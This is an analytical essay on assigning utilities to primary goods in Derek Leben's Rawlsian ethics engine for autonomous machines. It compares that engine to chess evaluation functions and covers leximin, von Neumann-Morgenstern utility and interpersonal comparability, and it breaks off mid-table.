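# Assigning numerical utilities to health, opportunity and other primary goods in a machine decision procedure

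## Primary goods and the machine that would distribute them

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous machines should act when their actions affect people. In some designs, the machine predicts what each available action would do to each person, assigns a number to each predicted result, and applies a rule to the numbers. The philosopher Derek Leben developed a design of this kind in *Ethics for Robots* (2019). His design assigns numbers to effects on primary goods, a category he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Primary goods are things that every person is assumed to want whatever else they want, such as opportunity.

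Suppose a driverless car with one passenger cannot stop in time to avoid four pedestrians, and will hit a wall if it swerves. The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), which summarises an article that preceded the book, gives made-up survival chances for this case. Everyone starts at 0.99. If the car brakes and goes straight on, each pedestrian's chance falls to 0.05; if it swerves, the passenger's falls to 0.01. A rule that adds up the chances favours swerving, with about 4.0 expected survivors against 1.2. The article's rule instead selects the action under which the worst-off person has the better chance of survival, so the car brakes, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. If those two figures were swapped, the car would swerve under the same rule, although the totals would hardly change.

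Leben also discusses a man named Bill, who is about to board a train to Boston when he needs the one to New York, where a meeting will decide the future of his career. The platform is too noisy for a warning, so a robot could either drag him to the right train or leave him alone. Dragging him would take away some of his freedom of movement, and leaving him would make him miss the meeting. Accident databases contain statistics on survival, but no figure for either of these losses.

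### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for the main institutions of their society if none of them knew which person in it they would be. He called this imagined situation the original position, and the missing knowledge the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil know general facts about human biology, psychology and economics, but not their own age, ethnicity, religion or plans in life. Even an entirely selfish person has to take everyone's interests seriously in this position, because any of those interests may turn out to be her own. Leben gives the example that nobody in the original position would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because she might be Norwegian.

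The veil also explains why Rawls wanted a list of goods. A person who does not know her own aims cannot work out which society would make her happiest, but she can work out which would give her the means to pursue almost any aim. Rawls also worried that a public standard of justice based on happiness would need an agreed way to compare the satisfactions of people who want very different things.

Leben considers Peter Singer's claim that a rich person gets less happiness from a $200 pair of shoes than a family gets from $200 of medicine that saves their child. He finds the claim extremely plausible, but he has no answer if the rich person insists that she gets more happiness from the shoes. Comparing one person's enjoyment of an opera with another's enjoyment of a video game is even harder. Leben argues that primary goods avoid this problem because losing them handicaps everyone equally. That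 is probably too strong, since losing a hand ruins more of a pianist's plans than a singer's. The veil of ignorance supports the weaker claim that a person who doesn't know whether she plays the piano has reason to want both hands.

### Two lists of goods

Rawls's social primary goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He classed health as a natural primary good, along with vigour and intelligence, reasoning that institutions influence it but do not directly control it. Leben's list consists of life, health, opportunity and essential resources.

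| Good | Rawls | Leben |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Health | A natural good, outside the social list | Listed |
| Opportunity | Listed | Listed; covers both a person's capacities and her surroundings |
| Rights and liberties | Listed | No separate entry; freedom of movement falls under opportunity |
| Income and wealth | Listed | Essential resources only |
| Self-respect | Its social bases are listed | Not on the main list, though he elsewhere counts respect for a person as an individual as a primary good |

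Much of the difference comes from who is distributing the goods. Rawls was writing about constitutions and economies, which can distribute votes, offices and income but not good health. A skidding car cannot distribute votes, but what it does in the next second may determine who keeps the use of their legs. Leben says openly that he is applying the theory to individual decisions and leaving politics aside, and for that purpose it makes sense to move health onto the list. However, an argument about Rawls's worst-off people, a social group with poor prospects over a whole life, does not automatically apply to Leben's worst-off person, who is whoever fares worst in one particular event.

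Leben supports his list by pointing out that it matches ordinary wrongs: homicide takes life, battery takes health, deception takes opportunity and theft takes resources. He calls everything else a secondary good, which some people want and others don't, and this includes wealth beyond essential resources. Bill's freedom of movement is a primary good and his meeting in New York is a secondary one, so the robot may not drag him anywhere without his consent. If he refuses, it must let him board the wrong train.

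### Utility, maximin and leximin

The numbers in these schemes are usually called utilities. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a person, but what it measures depends on how it is defined. Kuipers (2016), in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, observes that in artificial intelligence it typically means the agent's own expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. He adds that a utility defined by the welfare of everyone in society is far harder to evaluate and that people in the field seldom seriously propose one. The utilities are chances of survival in the car example and amounts of primary goods in Leben's general scheme.

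Maximin is the rule that picks the action whose worst-off person does best. Leben illustrates it with four people and two actions:

- Action A gives them 5, 2, 9 and 8, so the lowest figure is 2.
- Action B gives them 4, 6, 5 and 3, so the lowest figure is 3.

Maximin picks B, although A has the larger total, 24 against 18.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that a self-interested person behind the veil would not accept such a rule. If she has an equal chance of being anyone, she should multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results, which favours the action with the biggest total. Suppose there are six people, and the choice is between giving 120 to one of them and nothing to the rest, and giving 10 to each. Her expected payoff is 20 from the first option and 10 from the second. Leben accepts this reasoning for a chooser who can work out her odds, but he places her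 behind what he calls a thick veil. She knows that somebody gets nothing, but she can't work out her odds because she doesn't know whether that means five people or five million, so the safe course is maximin.

The rule depends on how much the veil hides. Leben prefers the thick veil partly because the rule it yields produces cooperation in the games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that he uses to test moral theories. He gives readers who don't accept that test little reason to drop Harsanyi's objection.

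Leximin is maximin with a way of breaking ties. When the lowest figures are equal, cross out one of them from each action and compare the next lowest, and so on:

- Action A gives three people 1, 2 and 2.
- Action B gives them 1, 1 and 2.

Both actions have a lowest figure of 1. Crossing out one 1 on each side leaves a lowest figure of 2 for A and 1 for B, so leximin picks A. In a 2016 paper, Leben preferred to cross out every copy of the tied figure at once. He later gave up that version because it treats these two actions as tied, even though A is better for one person and worse for nobody.

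The change matters when lives are at stake. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and every death is scored the same, the 2016 rule chooses at random, while leximin diverts the trolley. The number of people affected counts again, but only when the losses being compared are exactly equal. In the car example, if the pedestrians and the passenger each have a 0.05 chance of survival, leximin has the car swerve and spares the four pedestrians. If the passenger's chance is 0.049, the car brakes instead. No accident statistics are accurate to a thousandth, so if an engine applied the rule literally, rounding would sometimes determine who dies.

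### The parts of the ethics engine

Leben calls a program that carries out this procedure an ethics engine, after the chess engine on which he models it. It has four parts:

1. A representation of the people affected and the primary goods each of them now has.
2. A map of the available actions and their likely outcomes in primary goods.
3. An evaluation of those outcomes, which gives each person a number under each action: the goods she is expected to have minus the goods she has now.
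4. A decision rule, leximin.

In an optional consent step between the third and fourth parts, the machine checks its assumed rankings with the people concerned if there is time.

His worked example has two people, Ethan with 12 units of primary goods and Sean with 34.

| Action | Ethan and Sean afterwards | Change for each | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | −9 and −30 | −30 |
| 2 | 33 and 48 | +21 and +14 | +14 |
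| 3 | 28 and 59 | +16 and +25 | +16 |

The engine picks the third action. (The book prints 14 where the subtraction gives 16, but the third action still wins, on the tie-break.) If the same outcomes are scored by what people end up with, the lowest holdings under the three actions are 3, 33 and 28, and the second action wins. Ethan, who had less to begin with, would be better off under it. The choice between counting changes and counting final holdings therefore decides the case before the engine applies leximin.

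Leben defends counting changes with an example about health on a scale from 0 to 100. One person is at 90 and five others are at 5. The first action would bring all six to 30, and the second would raise the healthy person to 99 and the rest to 10. The first action is better judged by final holdings but much worse judged by changes, because the healthy person loses 60 points, and in his view it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the condition of others. Many people will share that reaction to taking someone's health away. But "worst-off" now means the person who loses most, where Rawls meant the person who has least, and someone behind the veil who might turn out to be one of the five has a clear reason to prefer 30 to 10. Leben answers that people in the original position would care about gains and losses as well as about where they end up. They might, but that doesn't show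 they would care about gains and losses alone, which the subtraction in part three assumes.

### Earlier machines that counted welfare

Proposals for ethical machines go back well before Leben. The statistician I. J. Good discussed them in a six-page chapter, *Ethical machines* (1986). Good had long advocated the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A machine that followed this principle on behalf of a whole population would need a utility for every person and a way to put those utilities on one scale.

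*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. The user names an action and a person it affects, then picks one of five descriptions, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. JEREMY converts the descriptions to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies each pair, and adds the products for everyone affected. For example, an action that is somewhat likely to please one person greatly and very likely to displease another slightly scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8, or 0.2.

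Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person could, given the same data. But the theory can approve of killing one person to save five, so they turned to a system that weighs several duties against each other. JEREMY also did not measure anyone's pleasure. It relied on the user's rough guess and could not check whether two users meant the same thing by "very pleasurable".

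Precise-looking figures can hide the same gap. Leben illustrates a utilitarian calculation with Singer's case of a passer-by who can save a drowning child at the cost of wet shoes. He values the shoes and the annoyance at 260 units, roughly in dollars. For the child, a girl of nine, he starts with the $500,000 that the United States government pays to the family of a soldier killed in action. He then adds $50,000 for each of her 72 remaining years, a figure that insurers use in deciding whether to cover dialysis, for a total of 4,100,000. This is a rough estimate, but the difference is so large that no plausible correction would change the decision. In the car example, four hundredths were enough to reverse it. Primary goods give the engine something other than pleasure or dollars to count, but it still needs a figure for the health and opportunity of every person under every action, and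 a source for those figures.

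## The chess engine's evaluation function as a model

Leben's proposal for getting these figures starts from chess. A chess program lists its available moves, works out the positions they lead to, scores each one, and plays the move with the best score. The part that produces the scores is an outcome evaluation function, which is anything that turns possible outcomes into one or more numbers. Chess programmers have worked on theirs for more than seventy years and can reliably test whether one function is better than another.

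### Why a chess program needs scores

In some games a short calculation shows who is winning. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave the example of Nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. To test a position, a player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary and lines up the digits in columns. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose to a careful opponent. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is losing. A machine with this test can play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

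Chess positions have exact values too. With perfect play by both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and in principle a program could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon calculated that this is hopeless in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side allows about 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game allows about 10^120. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Stockfish's developers report that their free program, which dominates computer tournaments, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best machines, but at that speed the first move would still take about 10^87 years.

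A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions where it stops. The score takes the place of the play it had no time to examine.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon offered a function as an illustration. In slightly shortened notation it is:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p refer to kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i refer to doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and m refers to mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. A positive total means White stands better. Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates and thought any chess principle probably has counterexamples.

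Suppose White can trade a queen for both of Black's rooks in an even position. After the trade, q is −1 and r is 2, so the formula gives 9 × (−1) + 5 × 2 = 1, and White is ahead by the value of a pawn. If the trade also leaves White with 25 legal moves against Black's 35, the mobility term subtracts 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the position is even again.

The score also depends on when the program takes it. Halfway through the trade, White has lost the queen and captured only one rook, so the formula gives −9 + 5 = −4, even though the trade is going as planned. Shannon warned that a function like this makes sense only in quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress, so the program has to follow the captures to their end before scoring the position.

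The engine also has to allow for the opponent, who wants the score to be low. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White plays the first move.

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the familiar piece weights of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 to the Modenese School, a group of eighteenth-century players, and lists several later revisions. Researchers at DeepMind derived values of 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen from the program AlphaZero. With these values, trading a queen for two rooks gains 2 × 5.63 − 9.5 = 1.76 pawns. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman's middlegame values are 5 and 9.75, which reduce the gain to 0.25. Both sets of values favor the side that gets the rooks, as Shannon's do, but the estimated gains differ by a factor of seven.

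No fixed weight can be right for every position. Tang and colleagues define a piece's value in a given position as the engine's score with the piece on the board minus its score with the piece removed. Their model, trained on about 12 million such values from grandmaster games, estimates that a black bishop is worth about 4.5 pawns in one position, where White's pawns block its diagonal. In another position, it estimates that a bishop on the same square is worth about 9.5 pawns because it supports an attack. Shannon's formula counts each bishop as 3 pawns, apart from any difference in the mobility term.

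### Scores learned from games

Stockfish used a formula of this general type, though far more elaborate, from its first release in 2008 until 2020, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). By then AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, had beaten it in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that result and describes Stockfish's response, version 12, which in September 2020 became the first official release to evaluate positions with a neural network. It gained roughly 130 points on the Elo rating scale, where a gap of that size predicts that the stronger player will take about 68 per cent of the points in a match.

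A neural network is a long calculation with very many adjustable weights. In training, a program feeds it a position, compares its output with a target score, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough positions, the outputs are close to the targets, without anyone having to decide what a rook is worth. The Stockfish developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1.

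By October 2026 Stockfish had reached version 19, which gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18. According to the release notes, its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, with target scores from a network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learns from games against itself. The targets are therefore another network's estimates, but that network learned from the results of actual games. The developers still choose what information the network receives, and for version 19 they added features that describe pairs of pawns.

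Since the network does not add up piece values, its output has no natural unit. The Stockfish developers now scale it so that a score of 1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. They fit the scale to games Stockfish plays against itself. The chances would be different against a weaker opponent or in a faster game.

The curve that links scores to chances is approximately logistic, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes. The developers last refitted it on 1 September 2026, with 109 million positions from about two million games, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records the result. For a displayed score s, with a standard amount of material on the board, the fitted curve is roughly:

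chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − s) / 0.2))

This gives a chance of winning of 0.7 per cent at a score of 0, 8 per cent at 0.5, 50 per cent at 1 and 92 per cent at 1.5. The first half-point adds about 7 percentage points and the second adds about 42, so equal increases in the score do not raise the chance of winning equally.

After the refit, a position that had shown 0.78 showed about 1.00, but Stockfish played the same moves. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo point out more generally that a chess program can transform its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. The size of the number matters to people who read it, but the program chooses a move only by which score is higher.

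### Leben's analogy

Leben's ethics engine replaces the chess pieces with people's primary goods, and the score with the change in each person's goods. He uses Shannon's piece weights as his example of an evaluation function, and he expects readers to be most doubtful that health and opportunity can be scored in a similar way.

Chess does help him against one kind of doubt, that health and opportunity are too complex to score. A chess position contains threats, weaknesses and plans that seem impossible to sum up in one number, yet crude sums of piece values were useful long before anyone could improve on them.

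Chess evaluation scores improved because every game has a result. If two programmers disagree about the relative value of a queen and two rooks, they can give each set of weights to a copy of the same program and have the copies play each other. Stockfish's developers can measure even small differences accurately this way, though it typically takes tens of thousands of games. There is no equivalent test for two ethics engines that weigh a hand against a career differently. If an engine's choice leads to someone losing a hand, nothing that happens afterwards reveals whether the other choice would have been better.

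Some of the numbers in an ethics engine can be checked against results. Leben imagines records in which one in 100 people survives being hit at 50 miles per hour and 95 in 100 similar people survive at 10, from which a computer could assign survival chances of 0.01 and 0.95. If half the people in later crashes at 50 miles per hour survived, the first figure would be wrong, just as a chess score is wrong if players keep losing from positions it rates as winning. Like the chess score, the figure holds only for similar conditions. Accident records can confirm that a pedestrian's chance is 0.05 and a passenger's is 0.01, but not that a car should act on the difference between those chances rather than on the expected number of survivors. Training a network on people's moral choices would supply results to check against, but the network would predict what people choose, which may not be what they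 ought to choose.

Leben could reply that moral theories do face an external test, since he judges them by the cooperation they produce in games. If that is the right test, cooperation is somewhat like winning in chess. But it tests only decision rules, because the payoffs are set in advance. Success in the games therefore can't show whether losing a hand should count as −20 or −30.

### One score for each person

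A chess engine can score each position with one number because the players' interests are exactly opposed. A score of +1 for White is −1 for Black, and the program never has to compare White's gain with Black's loss. In an accident, all the people involved could fare well or badly together, so the ethics engine needs a separate number for each person.

These figures can't be rescaled nearly as freely as chess scores. Suppose one action gives two people 4 and 6, and another gives them 5 and 3. Maximin picks the first action, because its lowest figure is 4 and the second action's is 3. Doubling the second person's figures leaves her own outcomes in the same order, but the actions now give 4 and 12, and 5 and 6, so maximin picks the second action. Stockfish's developers can change the unit of its scores without affecting any move, but changing the unit for one person can change who gets hurt.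 An ethics engine therefore has to measure everybody in the same unit, which a chess engine does not have to do.

Maximin closely resembles Shannon's procedure, since both choose the option whose lowest number is highest, but the reasons differ. A chess program assumes the worst reply because its opponent is trying to find it. Nobody in a car accident is trying to make the worst outcome happen, so Leben can't use the same reason and needs the original position to explain why the lowest number should decide.

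An average can also hide a risk. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), Leela's networks originally produced a single expected score in which a draw counted as half a win, so 0.5 could mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Since July 2019 they have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Leben suggests that his engine could multiply payoffs by their likelihoods, which would create the same ambiguity. A person with 50 units for certain and a person with an equal chance of 0 and 100 would both score 50, which is odd in an engine that Leben builds around the worst case.

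### Sacrifices and paths

A chess player will give up a queen to force checkmate three moves later, because only the end of the sequence counts. Leben rejects this reasoning for decisions about people, since he thinks some harms are unacceptable even if they lead to greater benefits later. His engine therefore applies leximin to the whole path of actions, not just to the final state.

His example has three people and six paths of three steps each. For every step he takes the lowest of the three people's changes in primary goods.

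| Path | Lowest change at each step | Lowest on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, −13 | −13 |
| 2 | 4, 9, −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5, −33, 8 | −33 |
| 5 | 5, −33, 15 | −33 |
| 6 | 5, −8, −1 | −8 |

A chess program that treated these as scores would aim for the 15 at the end of path 5. Leben's rule avoids that path because somebody falls to −33 on the way. In the book, Leben names path 2 as the winner, with a lowest value of 4, but path 2 ends at −1, and the path whose lowest value is 4 is path 3. This is presumably a slip, and it doesn't affect his point, since path 3 also ends lower than path 5.

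The figures along a path can belong to different people. On path 5, the 5 belongs to the first person and the −33 to the third. Leben gives no individual figures for the last step, but the lowest is 15, so the third person must end with at least 15. He accepts that his rule blocks such a path even when the person harmed benefits in the long run. His reason is that spreading goods over time is no different from spreading them over people.

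That is hard to accept in medicine. Suppose a small child has a hip problem. An operation would put her at −10 for a few months and at +20 for the rest of her life. Without it, she would slowly fall to −5 and stay there. Leben's rule rules out the operation because −5 is higher than −10. Someone behind the veil of ignorance who might turn out to be this child would want the operation, and the consent step doesn't help because she is too young to consent. The rule would still allow painful treatment to prevent a death, since death has a lower value than the treatment. It goes wrong when treatment is briefly worse than the illness would ever become. It also ignores duration, so a minute at −10 counts as much as ten years at −10.

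Shannon would have told the program not to score the middle of the operation, just as it shouldn't score a half-finished exchange of queens. Leben has a good reason to depart from him, because the patient suffers during those months, while nobody suffers when White is temporarily a queen down. That is a reason to count the bad months, but it is far from enough to justify letting the worst moment outweigh the sixty years that follow.

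### Bostrom's rough guide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, made the same comparison with a more modest aim. In this talk, which he gave at a conference on effective altruism in Oxford, he described a chess function with terms for material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. He then compared it with the standards that economists use for public policy. One of Bostrom's slides writes such a standard in the same form:

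(c1 × GDP) + (c2 × employment) + (c3 × equality) + (c4 × environment) + …

Bostrom called this sum a "useful approximation of true value" that is easier to work with when making decisions. He did not claim that moral goodness consists of this sum, and the next slide shows a question mark in place of the function for moral goodness itself.

For a utilitarian who cares about the very long term, he suggested a stand-in called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a rule of thumb at best and described a case in which it fails. If some possible futures are much worse than extinction, it could be right to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to make those futures less likely. He could recognise this failure because he was comparing the rule with the total value of the future.

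Maxipok is still too abstract to guide most decisions, so Bostrom looked for more concrete quantities to replace it, such as wisdom and international cooperation. He wanted quantities that people can recognise from a distance and have strong reason to think are good. "Maximise expected value" fails the first condition, because it doesn't help a person know what to do. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count but fails the second, because nobody knows whether more would be better. A quantity may belong in an evaluation function for one purpose but not for another. Economic growth, for example, got a question mark on Bostrom's list, although GDP has a place in the policy formula.

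### Estimates and definitions

An evaluation function can estimate something beyond itself, or it can define what counts as better for the procedure that uses it. Most of Shannon's formula is an estimate. The 9 for a queen summarizes what tends to happen in games, and it would be wrong if queens turned out to be less useful. But Shannon chose 200 for the king so that checkmate would outweigh everything else on the board, and he remarked that any sufficiently large number would do. No series of games could show that the king is worth 180, because the 200 only encodes the rule that checkmate ends the game.

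Bostrom plainly intends an estimate. Leben's position is less clear. He says that people can make more or less accurate estimates of health and opportunity, and he treats primary goods as a default measure of what a person prefers, which that person can correct. In one of his examples, a robot shop assistant refuses to sell cigarettes because they would lower the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004 per cent. Leben thinks the robot must give way once the customer says she prefers the cigarettes. That makes sense if the robot's figures were a wrong guess at her preferences.

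When the customer can't be asked, though, his theory has nothing further for the numbers to estimate, because it defines the right action as the one that leximin selects from the changes in primary goods. He could say that the numbers estimate what a person in the original position would care about, but no one can observe her choices, and he holds that she would have no settled view about how much health is worth in terms of opportunity. So a survival chance in his engine is an ordinary estimate, but ranking actions by the largest loss of primary goods is part of how he defines the right action. He uses the chess engine's approximate function as if it were the exact one.

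How serious an objection is can depend on whether the score is an estimate or a definition. For example, Leben's list leaves out friendship. If the score is an estimate, this may do little harm, since people with good health and plenty of opportunity may also tend to have friends. A designer who found that they don't could add a term. If the score is a definition, an action that destroys a friendship but leaves everyone's primary goods unchanged isn't wrong, and more data can't correct that.

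If the scores are estimates, a machine that searches hard for high scores may find actions that raise the number without improving what it is supposed to track. Such optimisation is less of a problem if the scores define what is better, but then even very small differences have to decide the action. Suppose the passenger's chance of survival is a thousandth below the pedestrians'. An engineer who regards the figures as estimates can treat them as equal and let the car swerve, but if the figures define what is better, the car has to brake.

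## What the numbers would have to mean

A survival chance of 0.05 means that about 5 in 100 people survive a crash of that kind. Leben also gives Ethan 12 units of primary goods and Sean 34, but he never defines a unit. This could be a problem because the engine subtracts these figures and compares the results between people, and some kinds of number, though useful, don't support either operation.

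### Orders and intervals

Numbers on an ordinal scale show only rank. On the Mohs scale of hardness, topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10 because each scratches the one before it. Geologists could change the figures to 8, 9 and 500 and the scale would work just as well, so the difference between 9 and 10 doesn't measure how much harder diamond is than corundum.

An interval scale also makes differences comparable. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 77, and the first rise is still twice the second. Multiplying every figure by the same positive number and adding a constant always preserves the ratio between two differences. Squaring the three Celsius figures keeps them in order but changes the rises to 300 and 225, so the first is no longer twice the second.

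Either kind of scale can describe one person without giving any way to compare her with someone else. A nurse may be sure that one patient is worse off than another (a comparison of levels) but not know which of them a drug would help more. Or she may know that the drug would help the first patient twice as much (a comparison of gains) without knowing who is worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, liken a set of separate personal rankings to unconnected contour maps that show only which way is up. Comparing levels joins the maps, and comparing gains requires something like the steepness of the slopes.

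The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, pointed out that conditions on welfare judgements often work by ruling out some kinds of information. This gives a practical test for an ethics engine. Its designer decides what the figures mean, changes them in ways that preserve that meaning, and checks whether the engine still picks the same action. If it doesn't, the choice depended on a feature of the figures that has no meaning.

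Leben needs the engine to compare how well different people fare, since nobody can be "worst-off" without a comparison. Without such comparisons, the engine would have only each person's separate ranking, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions can combine such rankings into one for the whole group unless it lets a single person dictate the result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this problem is to use richer information about how well people fare.

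### Utility from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to build an interval scale for one person from their choices between gambles. Suppose Bill, who is still on the platform, would most like to reach his New York meeting on time and would least like to end up in Boston. Taking a later train and arriving late falls in between. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then ask Bill to choose between arriving late for certain and a gamble that gets him there on time with probability p and otherwise sends him to Boston. He will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and refuse it if p is close to 0. If he is indifferent when p is 0.7, arriving late has a utility of 0.7.

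The figure has consequences for his other choices. Suppose he can choose between two gambles. The first gives him an 80 per cent chance of arriving late and a 20 per cent chance of Boston. The second gives him a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 50 per cent chance of Boston. Arriving late is as good to him as a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time, so the first gamble is worth a 56 per cent chance of arriving on time (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The second is worth only a 50 per cent chance, so he should choose the first.

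Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such figures exist for anyone whose preferences meet three conditions. She must rank all gambles consistently. For any outcome she ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good to her. If she replaces one part of a gamble with something she likes equally well, she must like the whole gamble as much as before. Real people sometimes violate this last condition, particularly when one of the options is certain.

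The end points are arbitrary. If Boston is 10 and arriving on time is 30, arriving late becomes 24. The step from Boston to arriving late is still seven thirds of the step from arriving late to arriving on time, so this is an interval scale. The steps also reflect Bill's attitude to risk. A more cautious man who minded being late exactly as much as Bill might demand a 0.85 chance before he would gamble, so his utility for arriving late would be 0.85. Health researchers score illnesses by asking people the same kind of question, a method called the standard gamble.

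Suppose that Carol is also on the platform and answers 0.7 too. Bill's career depends on his meeting, while Carol is going to New York for lunch and would be only mildly annoyed to end up in Boston. Their answers are the same because each of them compares outcomes only with others on their own list. The method does not relate the distance between 0 and 1 on her list to the distance on his. d'Aspremont and Gevers therefore connect this kind of rationality with an interval scale for each person and no comparison between people.

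One way to force a comparison between people is to treat everyone's range from worst to best as equally important, rescale each person's figures to run from 0 to 1, and add them up. Arrow objected that adding an option everybody likes least could then change which option comes first. Suppose three actions give one person 1, 0.4 and 0 and another person 0, 0.7 and 1. The second action has the largest total, 1.1. The machine then finds a fourth action that is much worse for the first person, and slightly worse for the second, than any of the original three. After rescaling to include it, the first person's figures for the original actions are 1, 0.94 and 0.9, and the second person's are about 0.09, 0.73 and 1. The third action now has the largest total, 1.9, although neither person has changed her mind about the original three.

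D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the objection is weaker if everyone's list always includes the same worst imaginable outcome. For example, an engine could put death at the bottom of every scale. But the gambles would still give no reason to think that the distance from death to the best outcome is the same for everyone, so the designer would have to add that assumption.

### What leximin needs

Leximin over levels, which compares what people end up with, needs only a single ranking of those levels across people. If a designer squares everyone's figures, and none is negative, the ranking doesn't change, so the choice doesn't either.

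A shared order is also enough to argue for leximin. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, uses four levels of utility, a, b, c and d, from highest to lowest. Someone who cares only about equality will think it at least as good for two people to have b and c as to have a and d, whatever the distances between the levels. Sen combines this judgement with the principle that an outcome is better if some people have more and nobody has less, regardless of who holds which position. A rule that satisfies both, ranks all possible outcomes, and compares any two using only the utilities in those two must be leximin. Peter Hammond and others had recently published similar derivations of Rawls's principle. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared five sets of such conditions, which differ mainly in what a planner knows about people's utilities.

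Because leximin uses so little information, it can't respond to the size of gains and losses. It prefers levels of 3 and 2 to levels of 10 and 1, and Sen points out that it would treat the choice exactly the same way if the 10 were a 4. It also can't respond to the number of people who lose. Sen considers a milder rule that gives priority to the worse-off person only when an action affects exactly two people, and reports a proof that, under the same general conditions, this rule leads back to full leximin.

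A chain of small steps shows why. Suppose three people start at 10, 100 and 100. Moving to 11, 20 and 100 affects two people and helps the worse-off one, so the milder rule ranks the new outcome higher. Moving from there to 12, 20 and 20 again affects two people and helps the worse-off one, so the rule ranks that outcome higher still. If its rankings are consistent, the rule must rank the last outcome above the first, although two people have lost 80 each so that one could gain 2. With smaller steps, the same argument works for a million people.

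Leben applies leximin to changes, so his engine has to determine whose gain is smallest or whose loss is largest. It doesn't have to determine who is better off. If a designer adds 100 to all of Sean's figures, before and after, the 100 cancels out in the subtraction. But the designer can't square everyone's figures, because this would change the sizes of the gains.

A utilitarian who adds up gains needs only slightly more information. Suppose a good has three possible levels, which one designer scores as 1, 2 and 4 and another as 1, 2 and 5. Both put all the possible gains in the same order, with the second step up larger than the first. But if either one person could take the second step or two people could take the first, the totals are equal on the first designer's scores, while the single person's gain is larger on the second designer's, so the order of gains can't settle which option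 is better. The figures come from d'Aspremont and Gevers, who add that the order is enough when the scores fill a continuous range, because a complete order of the gains then fixes their proportions. Health and opportunity plausibly vary continuously.

| Rule | Comparison it needs between people | Harmless change to the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin over levels | Who is better off | Squaring everyone's, if none is negative |
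| Leximin over changes | Who gains or loses more | Adding 100 to all of one person's |
| Largest total | How many times larger one gain is than another | Adding 100 to all of one person's |
| Largest product of gains | None | Doubling all of one person's |

The rule in the last row comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. In Ethan and Sean's case, it multiplies 21 by 14 to get 294 for the second action, and 16 by 25 to get 400 for the third. Doubling Sean's figures doubles both products, so the third action still ranks first. But d'Aspremont and Gevers define the rule only for outcomes that leave everyone better off than before, so it could not be applied to an unavoidable collision.

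This is awkward for Leben because his rule requires him to answer the same kind of question about primary goods that he thought utilitarians couldn't answer about the shoes and the medicine. The rule then makes little use of the answer. It ranks gains of 3 and 2 above gains of 10 and 1, just as it did with the corresponding levels.

### Levels and changes in the two-person case

The case of Ethan and Sean shows how much depends on what the numbers mean. The table omits the first action because it leaves both of them far worse off and loses on every version of the figures.

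| | Ethan and Sean | Changes | Squared figures | Changes in squared figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 and 34 | | 144 and 1,156 | |
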